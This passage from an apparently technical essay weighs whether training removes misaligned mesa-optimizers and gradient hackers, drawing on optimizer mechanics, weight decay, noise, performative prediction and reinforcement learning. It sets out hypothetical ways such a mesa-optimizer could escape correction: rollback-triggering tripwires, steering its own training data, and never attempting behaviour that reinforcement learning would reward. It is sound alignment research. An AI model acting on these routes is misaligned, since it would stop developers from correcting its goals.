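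Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. It keeps a running total M of gradients, in which older ones count for less. M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V specify directions and the diagonal matrix Σ specifies how strongly M acts along each. Muon steps along UVᵀ, which keeps the directions and sets all the strengths to 1. To avoid computing U and V, DeepSeek-V4 approximates UVᵀ by dividing M by its overall size and then applying a polynomial ten times. In a calculation with the published coefficients, a direction with a ten-thousandth of M's size gets essentially a full step. A direction with a millionth of M's size gets about 8% of a full step, whereas gradient descent would give it a millionth.

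Muon can also move a weight whose gradient is exactly zero. If M has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), then UVᵀ has the rows (0.45, 0.89) and (0.89, −0.45), so the bottom-right weight moves even though changing it alone wouldn't affect the loss. Muon leaves a weight alone if its whole row or column of M is zero. Otherwise, a parameter that stores a mesa-objective could drift with no gradient of its own, but nothing would steer it towards the base objective.

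Adam and Muon reduce the problem of bad conditioning but don't remove it. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) describes the loss as a river valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor, and tries to explain why Muon is usually fast only early in training. Its experiments suggest switching to AdamW for the later stages.

Millidge proposes finding suspicious regions by inspecting the matrix of second derivatives. A large network has many flat directions, including at least one for every ReLU neuron, so a flat direction isn't suspicious in itself.

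### Parts of the network that block gradients

Millidge expects gradient hackers, if they exist, to form around parts of a network that pass information forward but no gradient back. Current models have several such parts.

DeepSeek-V4 limits certain activations to the range from −10 to 10 to stop extreme values from disrupting training. An activation that would have been 15 becomes 10, and slightly changing the weights that produce it has no effect, so those weights get no gradient through it. A circuit could in principle use this to send an on-off signal, with the activation far above 10 on some inputs and far below −10 on others. But the weights that receive the signal would still get gradients. If the signal increased the loss, gradient descent would adjust those weights until the signal had no influence, leaving the circuit that sends it intact.

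The attention mechanism of *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) blocks gradients more completely, and DeepSeek-V4 uses a similar design. A small component, the lightning indexer, scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention layer reads only those with the highest scores. *IndexCache* (2026) explains that the indexer learns by imitating the main layer's attention pattern, and that its gradients stay separate from the rest of the model's. The prediction loss therefore doesn't correct the indexer directly. If a circuit in the indexer gave a relevant token a low score, the imitation loss should correct it in the first stage of training, when the main layer still attends to every earlier token. That correction is weaker afterwards, because the main layer no longer reads the tokens that the indexer leaves out. This leaves a gap in credit assignment, though the indexer has little room for a mesa-optimizer.

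Sparse expert routing blocks gradients on a larger scale. Each expert layer in DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 256 experts, or separate blocks of weights, plus one that every token uses. A router picks six of the 256 for each token, and the other 250 get no gradient from that token. Gradient descent would not correct an expert that the router never picked.

An idle expert would have no effect on the output, and it would be hard for an expert to stay idle. The average expert handles about 1.8 million tokens in a batch of 75.5 million, and DeepSeek adjusts the router during training to keep the load balanced. In the first three expert layers, a fixed rule assigns the tokens, so nothing the network learns can change which experts receive them. An expert could still contain a circuit that acts only on inputs missing from the training data, but so could an ordinary network.

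Low-precision arithmetic might also help a misaligned mesa-optimizer survive training. EleutherAI's discussion left open whether a model could make its gradients so small that the computer would round them to zero. This is difficult in the common 16-bit format bfloat16, which can represent numbers down to about 10⁻³⁸. However, bfloat16 can lose a small update when adding it to a much larger weight. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers differ by between 0.4% and 0.8%, so rounding to the nearest one would cancel an update that changes a weight by 0.003%.

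Developers usually avoid losing small updates to rounding by keeping a more precise copy of the weights for updates. DeepSeek-V4's training also rounds the experts' gradients up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result right on average, and then adds them up in 32-bit arithmetic. A small, steady gradient therefore still changes the weights. A mesa-optimizer could exploit rounding only where the engineers had been careless, and they already have a reason to look for such mistakes because lost updates make the model worse.

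Millidge is right that developers know where most of these blocks are, because they wrote them into the program. A learned on-off signal through a limited activation wouldn't be in the code. Developers would have to measure the activations to find one, and interpret the circuit to some extent to decide whether it mattered.

### Momentum and rollbacks

Real training isn't quite stateless, because momentum carries past gradients into later updates, but the effect is short-lived. At DeepSeek-V4's momentum setting of 0.95, a gradient's influence on the running total halves about every 14 steps and is below 1% after 100. Developers have good reason to keep momentum, since *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later* (2026) found that Muon performed worse without it.

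A gradient hacker could hardly exploit momentum, which retains past gradients for only a few dozen steps. It would have to lower the loss for a while and then do its harm within that window, but a network trained on shuffled text has no information about which step it is on. Momentum slightly delays the correction but otherwise favours neither the gradient hacker nor gradient descent.

Rollbacks bear on Millidge's claim that gradient descent will set off a tripwire and then repair the damage. When DeepSeek's training system detects a sudden jump in the loss, it returns the model to an earlier state and temporarily uses routing choices computed from older parameters. If a change to the mesa-objective set off a tripwire that caused such a jump, the rollback would undo the change. A tripwire could therefore protect the mesa-objective in this training system, even if it would not under gradient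 descent alone.

But training would then resume from the earlier state, and the same gradient would push towards the tripwire again. Repeated loss spikes would also attract the engineers' attention. DeepSeek found that simple rollbacks didn't stop its ordinary loss spikes from recurring. It traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, and admits that it doesn't fully understand why its remedies work.

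### Weight decay

Weight decay is the clearest example of a force that acts where the loss is flat. At each step it multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical coefficient for language models. With a learning rate of 0.0003, an unused weight loses 0.003% of its value per step, and after 100,000 steps

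(1 − 0.0003 × 0.1)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

The weight has shrunk to about 5% of its original size. If a circuit's effect depends on the product of two such weights, the effect has shrunk to about 0.25%.

This calculation follows the convention of PyTorch, a common programming library. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) points out that PyTorch's standard AdamW multiplies the decay coefficient by the learning rate. The calculation also relies on AdamW applying decay separately from the gradient. Ordinary Adam adds a penalty on large weights to the gradient and rescales them together. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) explains that weights with large past gradients then shrink less, whereas AdamW shrinks all weights at the same rate.

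Current training runs are longer than 100,000 steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash trained on 32 trillion tokens, or about 424,000 steps at its full batch size. At its learning rate of 0.00027 and weight decay of 0.1, an unused weight would shrink to about a hundred-thousandth of its original size. This estimate is somewhat off because the run began with smaller batches and ended with a lower learning rate, but a circuit that fell out of use early would still have almost disappeared by the end.

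Wang and Aitchison, as summarized in *Straight to Zero*, describe the same process as a moving average. AdamW's weights average past updates over a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps, which is about 33,000 steps in the example above, so a network gradually loses whatever later gradients don't renew. *Power Lines* (2025) uses this timescale to choose the decay coefficient for larger training runs. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) studies how well a finished model does on the batches it trained on at different times, and finds that the pattern depends far more on this timescale than on Adam's own running averages.

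An unused weight shrinks this far only if its gradient is practically zero. If the gradient is pure noise, Adam scales the noise to steps of normal size, and the weight fluctuates randomly with a typical size of about √(η/2λ), or 0.04 in the example. The weight's old value still fades at the same rate, so noise overwrites the circuit.

Decay does much less to weights that useful computations also need. If a useful computation adds 5(w − 1)² to the loss, then under plain gradient descent a decay coefficient of 0.1 moves the best value of w from 1 to 0.99, which barely affects any other circuit that relies on w. Under AdamW, a gradient whose mean is 0.2% of its noise is enough to hold a weight at 0.02. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) measured what affected the size of the weights in Pythia-70M, a small language model. While the weights were growing,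 the learning signal made up 88–94% of the total effect, and noise contributed little.

Normalization layers also weaken the effect of weight decay. They divide a set of activations by their overall size, so shrinking all the weights that feed them by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. DeepSeek-V4 normalizes each attention head's queries, which determine which tokens the head reads. If a mesa-optimizer were the only thing using a head, the head's query weights could shrink to 5% of their original size without changing which tokens it reads. The head's output weights would still decay, so its influence would fall unless something useful depended on it. Noisy updates also change a query's direction more when its weights are smaller, which would eventually scramble the head's attention pattern.

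Weight decay does not apply to every parameter. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) exempts biases, scaling factors and the parameters it trains with a third update rule. Decay would not shrink a mesa-objective stored entirely in those parameters, but it would shrink the ordinary weights that use it.

### Noise that simplifies a network

The random choice of each batch also moves the parameters in SGD. If this noise is not the same everywhere, the random steps may not be equally likely to help or harm a circuit. Suppose each step multiplies a number by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance. The two factors average 1, but one step of each leaves 0.75 of the original, and after 100 steps the typical result is less than a millionth of it. The number moves less as it gets closer to zero, so once small it tends to stay small.

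Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stochastic Collapse* that the noise in SGD can do this to neurons. They studied invariant sets, which are regions of parameter space that SGD cannot leave once it has entered. If a neuron's incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias are all zero, and its activation function gives zero for a zero input, every gradient for those parameters is also zero. The two-weight circuit is the simplest case, because each weight's gradient has the other weight as a factor, so both gradients are zero when both weights are. Another invariant set occurs when two neurons in a layer have identical weights, because they then receive identical gradients and SGD keeps them identical.

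Training almost never starts in such a set, so the question is whether noise draws the network towards one. In one dimension, with the set at θ = 0, Chen and colleagues prove that it does if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

L″ is the curvature of the loss, and D measures the noise, which grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size. The condition can hold even if L″ is negative, so noise can trap SGD at a local maximum of the loss. In the lecture *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)*, Ganguli (2023) compared this to a mountain with a very cold top and hot slopes. A particle on the slopes gets knocked about until it happens to reach the top, where it freezes. For a single neuron, collapse occurs when the noise is large compared with how useful the neuron is.

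Chen and colleagues looked for the effect in two image classifiers. They trained VGG-16 for 100,000 steps and ResNet-18 for a million, and counted two neurons as identical if their weights differed by less than 10%. Several layers ended up with large clusters of nearly identical neurons. In VGG-16, the number of independent neurons dropped sharply where the layers widen from 256 to 512 channels, which suggests that the collapse was removing spare capacity. Higher learning rates and randomly mislabelling some images both strengthened the collapse. Batch size had no clear effect, although the theory predicts that smaller batches should act like higher learning rates.

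In another experiment, the training loss levelled off after 10,000 steps, but the learning rate stayed at 0.1 for up to 30,000 more before it was lowered. The longer it stayed at 0.1, the fewer independent neurons remained and the better the final network did on new images. The networks were therefore still becoming simpler after the loss had levelled off.

These image experiments also all used weight decay, with a coefficient of 0.0005. At a learning rate of 0.1, that alone would shrink an unused weight to under 1% of its original size in 100,000 steps, along with any difference between two neurons that no gradient maintained. Raising the learning rate strengthens both decay and noise, so those results can't separate the two effects. The mislabelling experiment is better evidence because it kept the learning rate and decay fixed, though wrong labels also weaken the useful signal that counteracts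 decay. Chen and colleagues didn't test transformers, but they expect much of the theory to apply to them.

Noise also moves a network among parameter settings with the same loss. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) analyses SGD with a very small learning rate η. SGD approaches the minimizers in a number of steps proportional to 1/η, then drifts among them over a number of steps proportional to 1/η². Chen and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, when the labels are noisy, this drift tends toward flatter minima.

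In the two-weight circuit, if the output is wrong by r on some example, one step of SGD with learning rate η multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²r². Without label noise, r soon reaches zero, and a large a survives after b has gone. With label noise, r never stays at zero, so a keeps drifting toward zero. If r is typically 0.1, a halves about every 14,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and about every 1.4 million steps at 0.01. Text has plenty of this noise, because even an ideal predictor can't be certain of the next token. Given enough time, SGD can therefore remove the disconnected circuit that gradient descent on the average loss would leave in place.

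### Whether these forces could support claim C

Weight decay and noise can favour one of two networks with the same training loss, which credit assignment can't do. The most promising target for removal is Cohen and Hutter's useless agent, which always approves the prediction. Suppose the network needs a total signal of 1 to go ahead with the prediction. The agent's route supplies the product of three weights, and a constant supplies the rest through a single weight. The squares of these weights sum to 3 when the agent supplies the whole signal, with its three weights each at 1, and to 1 when the constant does. Every shift from the agent to the constant lowers the sum, so plain gradient descent with weight decay would gradually replace the agent even though the training loss stayed the same.

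The result changes if the agent's three weights also help to predict what people in a text will do. The network then has to keep those weights, so using the constant for the agent's job wouldn't lower the weight penalty. The result therefore also depends on whether Byrnes or Hubinger is right about planning in text predictors. If planning for the network's own goals needs a lot of extra machinery, decay has a lot to remove. If it mostly reuses the machinery for predicting people, decay would remove little more than the connections that apply that machinery to the network's own goals, and only if the predictions didn't depend on those connections.

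In a deceptively aligned model, the predictions may well depend on the weights that encode the goal. If weight decay weakened the goal until the model stopped cooperating, the gradient would restore it. The loss doesn't constrain which goal the model has, as long as that goal makes it cooperate, so among such goals weight decay only favours those that can be stored with smaller weights.

SGD noise also cannot directly change a mesa-objective that affects no prediction on any training example. Stochastic collapse and drift need individual examples to produce gradients, even if these average out to zero, and such an objective has a zero gradient on every example. It could still drift if it shared weights with other computations, or if Muon moved its weights along with their neighbours, but the result could easily be another misaligned objective.

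Claim C is therefore plausible for a mesa-optimizer that is separate from the useful parts of the network and does nothing during training. Long runs with ordinary weight decay should gradually remove it, and the calculation for DeepSeek-V4-Flash suggests that such runs are more than long enough. These forces give little support to claim C for a mesa-optimizer that produces the network's good predictions or shares most of its weights with the circuits that do.

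## Why the data must be independent of the model

Everything so far assumes that the model has no influence over its training examples. Millidge excludes reinforcement learning and adaptive data sampling from his argument because, in those settings, a gradient hacker's outputs can steer the data in ways that strengthen the gradient hacker.

Gradient descent corrects a harmful circuit only because some examples expose its errors. A mesa-optimizer that could keep those examples out of the training data could avoid correction without resisting its gradient. For example, gradient descent won't correct the maze agent that seeks red things as long as every door it meets is red. If the agent could choose its own mazes, it could avoid blue doors. On IID data, blue doors appear at the same rate whatever the agent does.

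### The term that SGD leaves out

Let p_θ(z) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gets the training example z, and ℓ(z, θ) its loss on that example. The average loss is

J(θ) = Σ p_θ(z) ℓ(z, θ)

Since θ appears in both factors, the product rule gives two terms. The gradient of p_θ equals p_θ times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇J(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z, θ)] + E[ℓ(z, θ) ∇log p_θ(z)]

where E is the average over the examples the model currently gets. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, write out the same two terms. Following the first improves the model's predictions on the examples it has. Following the second makes examples with a low loss more common. On IID data p_θ doesn't depend on θ, so the second term is exactly zero.

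Even if the data depend on the model, ordinary SGD computes only the first term. It treats the batch as fixed and backpropagates the loss through the network, so it can't capture how the parameters affect later batches through the outside world. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) proposes an algorithm that uses both terms, but nobody would use it by accident because, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), it relies on an explicit model of how the data respond to the parameters.

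Suppose a weight k controls how often a model does something that makes its later training text trivial to predict. If a fraction k of the examples then has a loss of 0 and the rest have a loss of 3, the average loss is 3(1 − k). Its derivative with respect to k is −3, so raising k would lower the average. That derivative comes entirely from k's effect on which examples arrive, but SGD only uses the derivative of the loss on examples that have already arrived. Since k doesn't affect the loss on those examples, that derivative is 0 and SGD doesn't change k.

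SGD therefore doesn't train a model either to make its data easier to predict or to leave the data unchanged. If a mesa-optimizer raised k because this served its own objective, SGD would not lower k again, even if the change made later text harder to predict.

### Predictions that affect what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard mathematical framework for this situation. A prediction is performative if it affects the predicted outcome. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. In the paper's notation, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on D(θ), which is J(θ) above. A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible performative risk. A performatively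 stable model has the lowest average loss of any model on the data that result from its own use, so retraining on those data wouldn't change it.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1. The model predicts that the chance of heads is 1/2 + θX, while the true chance is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so ε measures how much the prediction affects the coin. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model predicts heads 75% of the time when X = 1, which is the true chance. The optimal model predicts 83% when the true chance is 77%. This exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the expected squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

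SGD converges to the accurate forecast, not the exaggerated one. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that SGD converges to a stable model whether the data respond after every update or only after several. The proof needs assumptions that deep networks don't meet, such as a strongly convex loss. Miller and colleagues construct a problem in which the usual methods converge to the stable model even though it has the highest performative risk of any model. These results are good evidence for part of Millidge's view, that plain SGD doesn't push a model to manipulate its data even when doing so would lower its loss.

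In a less reassuring example of theirs, the model predicts θx and the outcome is random with an average of θx, so the prediction is right on average whatever θ is. Every value of θ is stable, and the average gradient that SGD follows is zero everywhere. If a mesa-optimizer's predictions caused the outcomes they predicted, gradient descent would have no error to correct.

A weaker version of this effect slows correction. In the two-weight circuit, suppose the training targets move a fraction s of the way towards the circuit's wrong output. The remaining error is (1 − s)ab, and SGD treats the shifted targets as fixed, so both slopes are multiplied by 1 − s. With s = 0.9, halving the error takes about 50 steps instead of 5. If s = 1, SGD does not correct the circuit, and if s is greater than 1, the error grows.

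### An outer loop that exploits the data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning algorithms exploit their influence on their own data. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as if it didn't.

In their supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers with mean zero, so the best prediction for the current step is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.25 to the current step's expected squared error, but removes the other number's entire variance from the expected error at the next step.

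Learners trained with plain SGD almost never learned to do this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The loss function stayed the same, but learners often made the manipulative prediction when populations were large and selection was frequent. The outer loop compares learners by their recent loss, so it copies learners that have made their own targets easier.

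The second test was a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. The training algorithm counted only the immediate reward, so the agent should have learned to defect, and it did when there was no outer loop. With population-based training, agents often cooperated, even when selection happened after every step and so couldn't reward longer-term plans. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favored cooperators because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, which raises its current reward. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, sometimes made the same mistake without an outer loop. It settled on mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point.

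The researchers also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's manipulation went to another. This nearly eliminated the problem in most versions of the two tests. It didn't help in a simulated news service, where population-based training made recommenders accurate sooner but also made users' interests drift faster.

People who train language models run outer loops too, when they compare several training runs and keep the best. If they compare the runs on a fixed set of text, no run can make that text easier, so this selection can't favour a model that manipulates its data. But if a developer has several models write training text and keeps the one whose text produces the best student, this selects models for their effect on data. The developer intends that, but the selection favours any text that raises the student's score, whether it teaches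 well or raises the score in some unwanted way.

### Dependence within a document

Pretraining on a shuffled collection of text is IID only if each document, or each long stretch of one, counts as a single example, because the tokens inside it depend heavily on each other. This dependence doesn't affect the derivation of the two terms, since the loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens, but it does affect which circuits gradient descent removes. A transformer stores activations at each token and reads them when it predicts later ones, so the loss on the fiftieth token also trains the computation at the tenth.

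Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much this matters. They write the gradient as

∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇_θᵢ ℓⱼ

where ℓⱼ is the loss at position j and θᵢ stands for the parameters as the network uses them at position i. The terms with j greater than i strengthen computations that help with later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without these terms and compared them with ordinary ones. On an artificial task that requires preparation in advance, the ordinary models' normalized loss was below 0.1, while the myopic models scored between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero would have scored 1.26.

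The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read from earlier positions scored 5.33, so most of what the network stores for later is information it needed for the current token anyway. In a comparison of Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, preparation was more important in larger models. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task. In one case it planned only the next few tokens, but it planned much further ahead when it had to find a path.

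These results qualify Millidge's claim that nothing can survive gradient descent by trading a higher loss now for a lower loss later. Within a document, a circuit can raise the loss on one token and make up for it on later ones, and gradient descent will keep the circuit if the total falls. This trade was small in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues trained a second network solely to predict the current token, with access to the ordinary model's stored activations, and its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

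Wheaton's argument about time horizons needs a similar qualification. Looking beyond the current token does help in pretraining, up to the length of the training text, but only through stored activations. During training the next token always comes from the document, whatever the network predicted, so no prediction can make the rest of the document easier to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a predictor as myopic if it makes each output the best possible prediction instead of choosing early outputs that make later predictions easier. A network can prepare for later tokens and still be myopic in this sense, and pretraining doesn't push it away from this myopia.

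Pretraining doesn't rule out anything else either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* lists several things that a language model might be, including an agent that wants to predict accurately over the long run. Such an agent might make the world more predictable if it had the chance. It never has the chance on a fixed body of text, so it makes the same predictions as a model that just predicts, and has the same loss. IID data remove the incentive to manipulate, along with every example that would expose a model inclined to do so. Credit assignment doesn't count against such an agent, though Byrnes's point that real-world planning adds complexity might.

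### Text that earlier models wrote

Developers collect a language model's pretraining text before training starts, so the model's outputs can't enter that text, though they can enter the text its successors train on. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%), and that the increase is speeding up. Among web pages that ChatGPT cited, the classifier used in *RAG Collapse* (2026) labelled 38.9% as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Developers filter the text they collect, so these figures don't measure the share of AI text in any model's training data.

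The data are fixed during any one training run, so the argument still applies to the model being trained. But gradient descent removes only what predicts the training text badly. If that text contains an earlier model's quirks, reproducing them lowers the loss. Millidge acknowledges this in a footnote, suggesting that AI "memes" could start to spread from one generation of models to the next.

By a rough calculation, most habits would die out. Suppose a quarter of the training text comes from the previous model, which always shows some habit in a certain context, while human writers never do. If the new model can't distinguish AI text from human text, it will show the habit 25% of the time in that context, and the next two models will show it about 6% and 1.6% of the time. For the habit to persist, text that shows it would have to be at least four times as likely as other AI text to get into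 the training data. Some text spreads that well, because people copy what they find striking. And if the new model can distinguish AI text, it will learn the habit in full for passages written by an AI, which is the role developers later train it to play.

Models can also pick up traits from text unrelated to those traits. In subliminal learning, a model that prefers owls writes text such as sequences of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on those sequences comes to prefer owls as well. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and Nanda, 2026) attributes most of the effect to a single direction in the model's activations, and finds that the effect requires an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. Adaptive optimizers keep occasional large gradients from overwhelming the small but consistent gradient that the numbers produce along that direction. Adam removes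 rare errors quickly for the same reason, so the optimizer that best supports Millidge's argument on clean data also spreads hidden traits best.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues say their account explains why subliminal learning doesn't transfer between different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer work in which it does transfer if the teacher's text covers a broad range of subjects, but agrees that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. Hidden signals should therefore transfer poorly from web text to a new model that starts from random parameters, and much better to a model that trains on its own outputs or those of a close relative.

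None of this requires a mesa-optimizer. A mesa-optimizer with a sufficiently long-term objective could try to influence its successors through web text, but it would have to guess which text developers would collect and what a different network would learn from it.

### Models that write or select their own examples

Developers also use models to write training examples, label them, and decide which ones to keep. If a separate model does this before training begins, the data are still independent of the model being trained. The IID condition fails when the model being trained writes, labels, or selects its own training data.

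Unfiltered outputs do surprisingly little. If q_θ(z) is the probability that a model writes the text z, the average gradient from training on its own fresh samples is

Σ q_θ(z) ∇log q_θ(z) = Σ ∇q_θ(z) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Such samples dilute the correction from other data but don't push the model anywhere on average.

Filtering changes this. If a developer keeps each sample with probability f(z), the average becomes

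Σ q_θ(z) f(z) ∇log q_θ(z)

which is the gradient of Σ q_θ(z) f(z), the fraction of samples that pass the filter. Training on filtered outputs is therefore a form of reinforcement learning with the filter as the reward, even though every update looks like ordinary next-token prediction. It also reinforces whatever else the surviving samples contain. A mesa-optimizer that wrote text good enough to pass, and expressed its own objective in the same text, would strengthen both.

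A model may be able to pass on a bias even without writing any training data. In Logit-Linear Selection, one of the methods in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, a teacher with the bias only scores existing examples, and the developer keeps those that agree with it.

Adaptive sampling chooses examples according to how the current model performs on them. Suppose the training program discards every token with a loss above 10, on the assumption that such text is garbage. If a circuit makes the model give the correct token a probability below 0.000045 on certain inputs, gradient descent will never correct the error on those inputs, although it would correct a milder one. This can happen even if the circuit contains no information about training. The opposite rule, which repeats the examples with the highest loss, would help remove rare errors like those in the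 lower rows of the two-weight table.

The reader who accused Farah of conflating mesa-optimization with gradient hacking also questioned why people were so confident that gradient hacking is hard. The reader thought influencing the training data was an obvious way to do it, and noted that training on model outputs is already common. Examples included synthetic pretraining text, methods that repeatedly train a model on its best previous attempts, and preference models built from the same base model that they later help to train. The reader had "almost zero clue" how a model would steer its training this way, but thought that people understand training too poorly to be confident either way.

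The reply on the thread doesn't answer the objection. It said that models have no incentive to shift the data, and that SGD would optimize away a mesa-optimizer that tried. SGD creates no such incentive because it ignores the second term of the gradient, but a mesa-optimizer with its own objective can have one without SGD. SGD also optimizes away only what raises the loss on the examples it receives, so however powerful it is, it gives no protection against a mesa-optimizer that can influence those examples. The reader was right that we shouldn't be confident here, though not knowing how a model could do something is also weak evidence that it could.

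### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In reinforcement learning, the model's outputs are the training data. REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, uses the formula for filtered outputs with the reward in place of f. Backpropagation still correctly computes how each parameter affected the probability of each output. But the model's behaviour determines which outputs it learns from, and Ngo's imagined agent, which leaves messages for its later versions, would exploit this dependence.

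Independent data matters most for behaviour that the model avoids. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the model takes that action with probability q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). In reinforcement learning, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to u is q(1 − q). If a human had supplied the action as a labelled example, the gradient of its log-probability would be 1 − q. When q is one in a million, the gradient is about a millionth in reinforcement learning and almost 1 with the labelled example. There is also a 99% chance that the model never takes the action in 10,000 attempts, in which case the reinforcement learning gradient estimated from those attempts is zero.

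In supervised learning, the gradient is strongest when the model gives the right answer the least probability. Reinforcement learning provides almost no gradient toward that answer, because the model rarely tries it. A mesa-optimizer could therefore protect its objective by never trying the behaviour that training would reinforce at that objective's expense. It would lose reward, but training can't reinforce an action the model never takes. Developers can partly fix this by training the model to imitate demonstrations of the missing behaviour, which is supervised learning.

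### Which stages of training the argument covers

The table shows how far claims A and B still apply at each stage. The IID condition does not support claim C at any stage, because a mesa-optimizer that does not increase training loss does not need to change its data.

| Stage | Can the model affect its own examples? | What remains of claims A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text collected in advance | No | Both apply, with the gaps already described |
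| Pretraining on text that includes earlier models' outputs | No, but earlier models could | Both apply, but training may teach the earlier models' habits |
| Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples | No | Both apply |
| Training on examples chosen by the current model's loss | Yes, through its errors | A applies only to errors on examples that the program keeps; B is doubtful |
| Training on the model's own filtered outputs | Yes | A applies only to behaviour that the model produces; B is doubtful |
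| Reinforcement learning | Yes | The same as for filtered outputs |

Developers usually run several of these stages in sequence, and each stage starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Even if pretraining produced no misaligned mesa-optimizer, reinforcement learning could create one. If a mesa-optimizer did survive pretraining by predicting as well as any other model, reinforcement learning would be its first opportunity to influence its own training data.

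## Evidence from in-context learning

The mesa-optimizers in this dispute are mostly hypothetical, but researchers studying in-context learning have found simple ones in small transformers. In-context learning is a model's ability to improve at a task from examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed. For example, if a prompt lists a few made-up words with their translations, a large language model can often translate a new sentence that uses them. Some researchers think transformers do this by running a learning algorithm on the examples. If so, gradient descent on the parameters has produced a second optimizer, which works on the activations.

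### A gradient step inside an attention layer

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how a single attention layer can do this. Suppose the input contains N examples, each a vector x with a label y, followed by a new vector x_q whose label the model has to predict. One way to predict it is to fit a linear model y = Wx to the examples. Starting from W₀, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the prediction for x_q by

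ΔW x_q = −(η/N) Σ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · x_q)

Each example contributes its current error, weighted by how similar its input is to x_q. An attention layer also adds up the values of other tokens, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. So von Oswald and colleagues chose weights that set the keys and queries to x, set the values to the errors W₀x − y, and multiply the total by η/N. The layer then carries out the gradient step, except for a minus sign that the final projection can remove. The construction needs linear attention, which omits the softmax that normally turns the match scores into proportions.

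Suppose W₀ is zero, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new input is 3. The match scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. Weighting the labels by these scores gives 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. With η = 0.4, the layer multiplies this by η/2 = 0.2 and predicts 6. A gradient step on the same examples moves W from 0 to 2, which also predicts 6. A learning rate of 0.4 is exactly right for these inputs, but a trained layer has to use one value that works well on average.

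To test whether training produces such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on random linear problems, with ten examples in each and new problems at every step. The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent with the best learning rate. When they rescaled the trained weights and averaged them with the hand-built ones, the loss stayed the same. The layer and gradient descent also got worse in the same way on inputs from a wider range than the training data. The layer is therefore probably running gradient descent or a related algorithm.

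Training found gradient descent and also improved on it in networks with several layers. These networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Their behaviour closely matched that of a variant that also transforms the inputs at each layer, which reduces the bad conditioning that slows ordinary gradient descent.

Whether the single layer counts as a mesa-optimizer is debatable. When W₀ is zero, the layer only adds up labels weighted by similarity, and we can call this a search for a good W only because we know it gives the same result as a gradient descent step on W. The deeper networks fit the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* better, because their successive layers keep reducing the error on the examples.

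### Learned optimizers from next-token prediction

Those networks learned from labelled examples. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) studied next-token prediction instead. Each training sequence consisted of vectors, and in the simplest task a random matrix W* turned each vector into the next, with some noise. Every sequence had a new matrix, so the network couldn't do well by memorizing one. The sequences came independently from a fixed distribution, so Millidge's argument covers this training.

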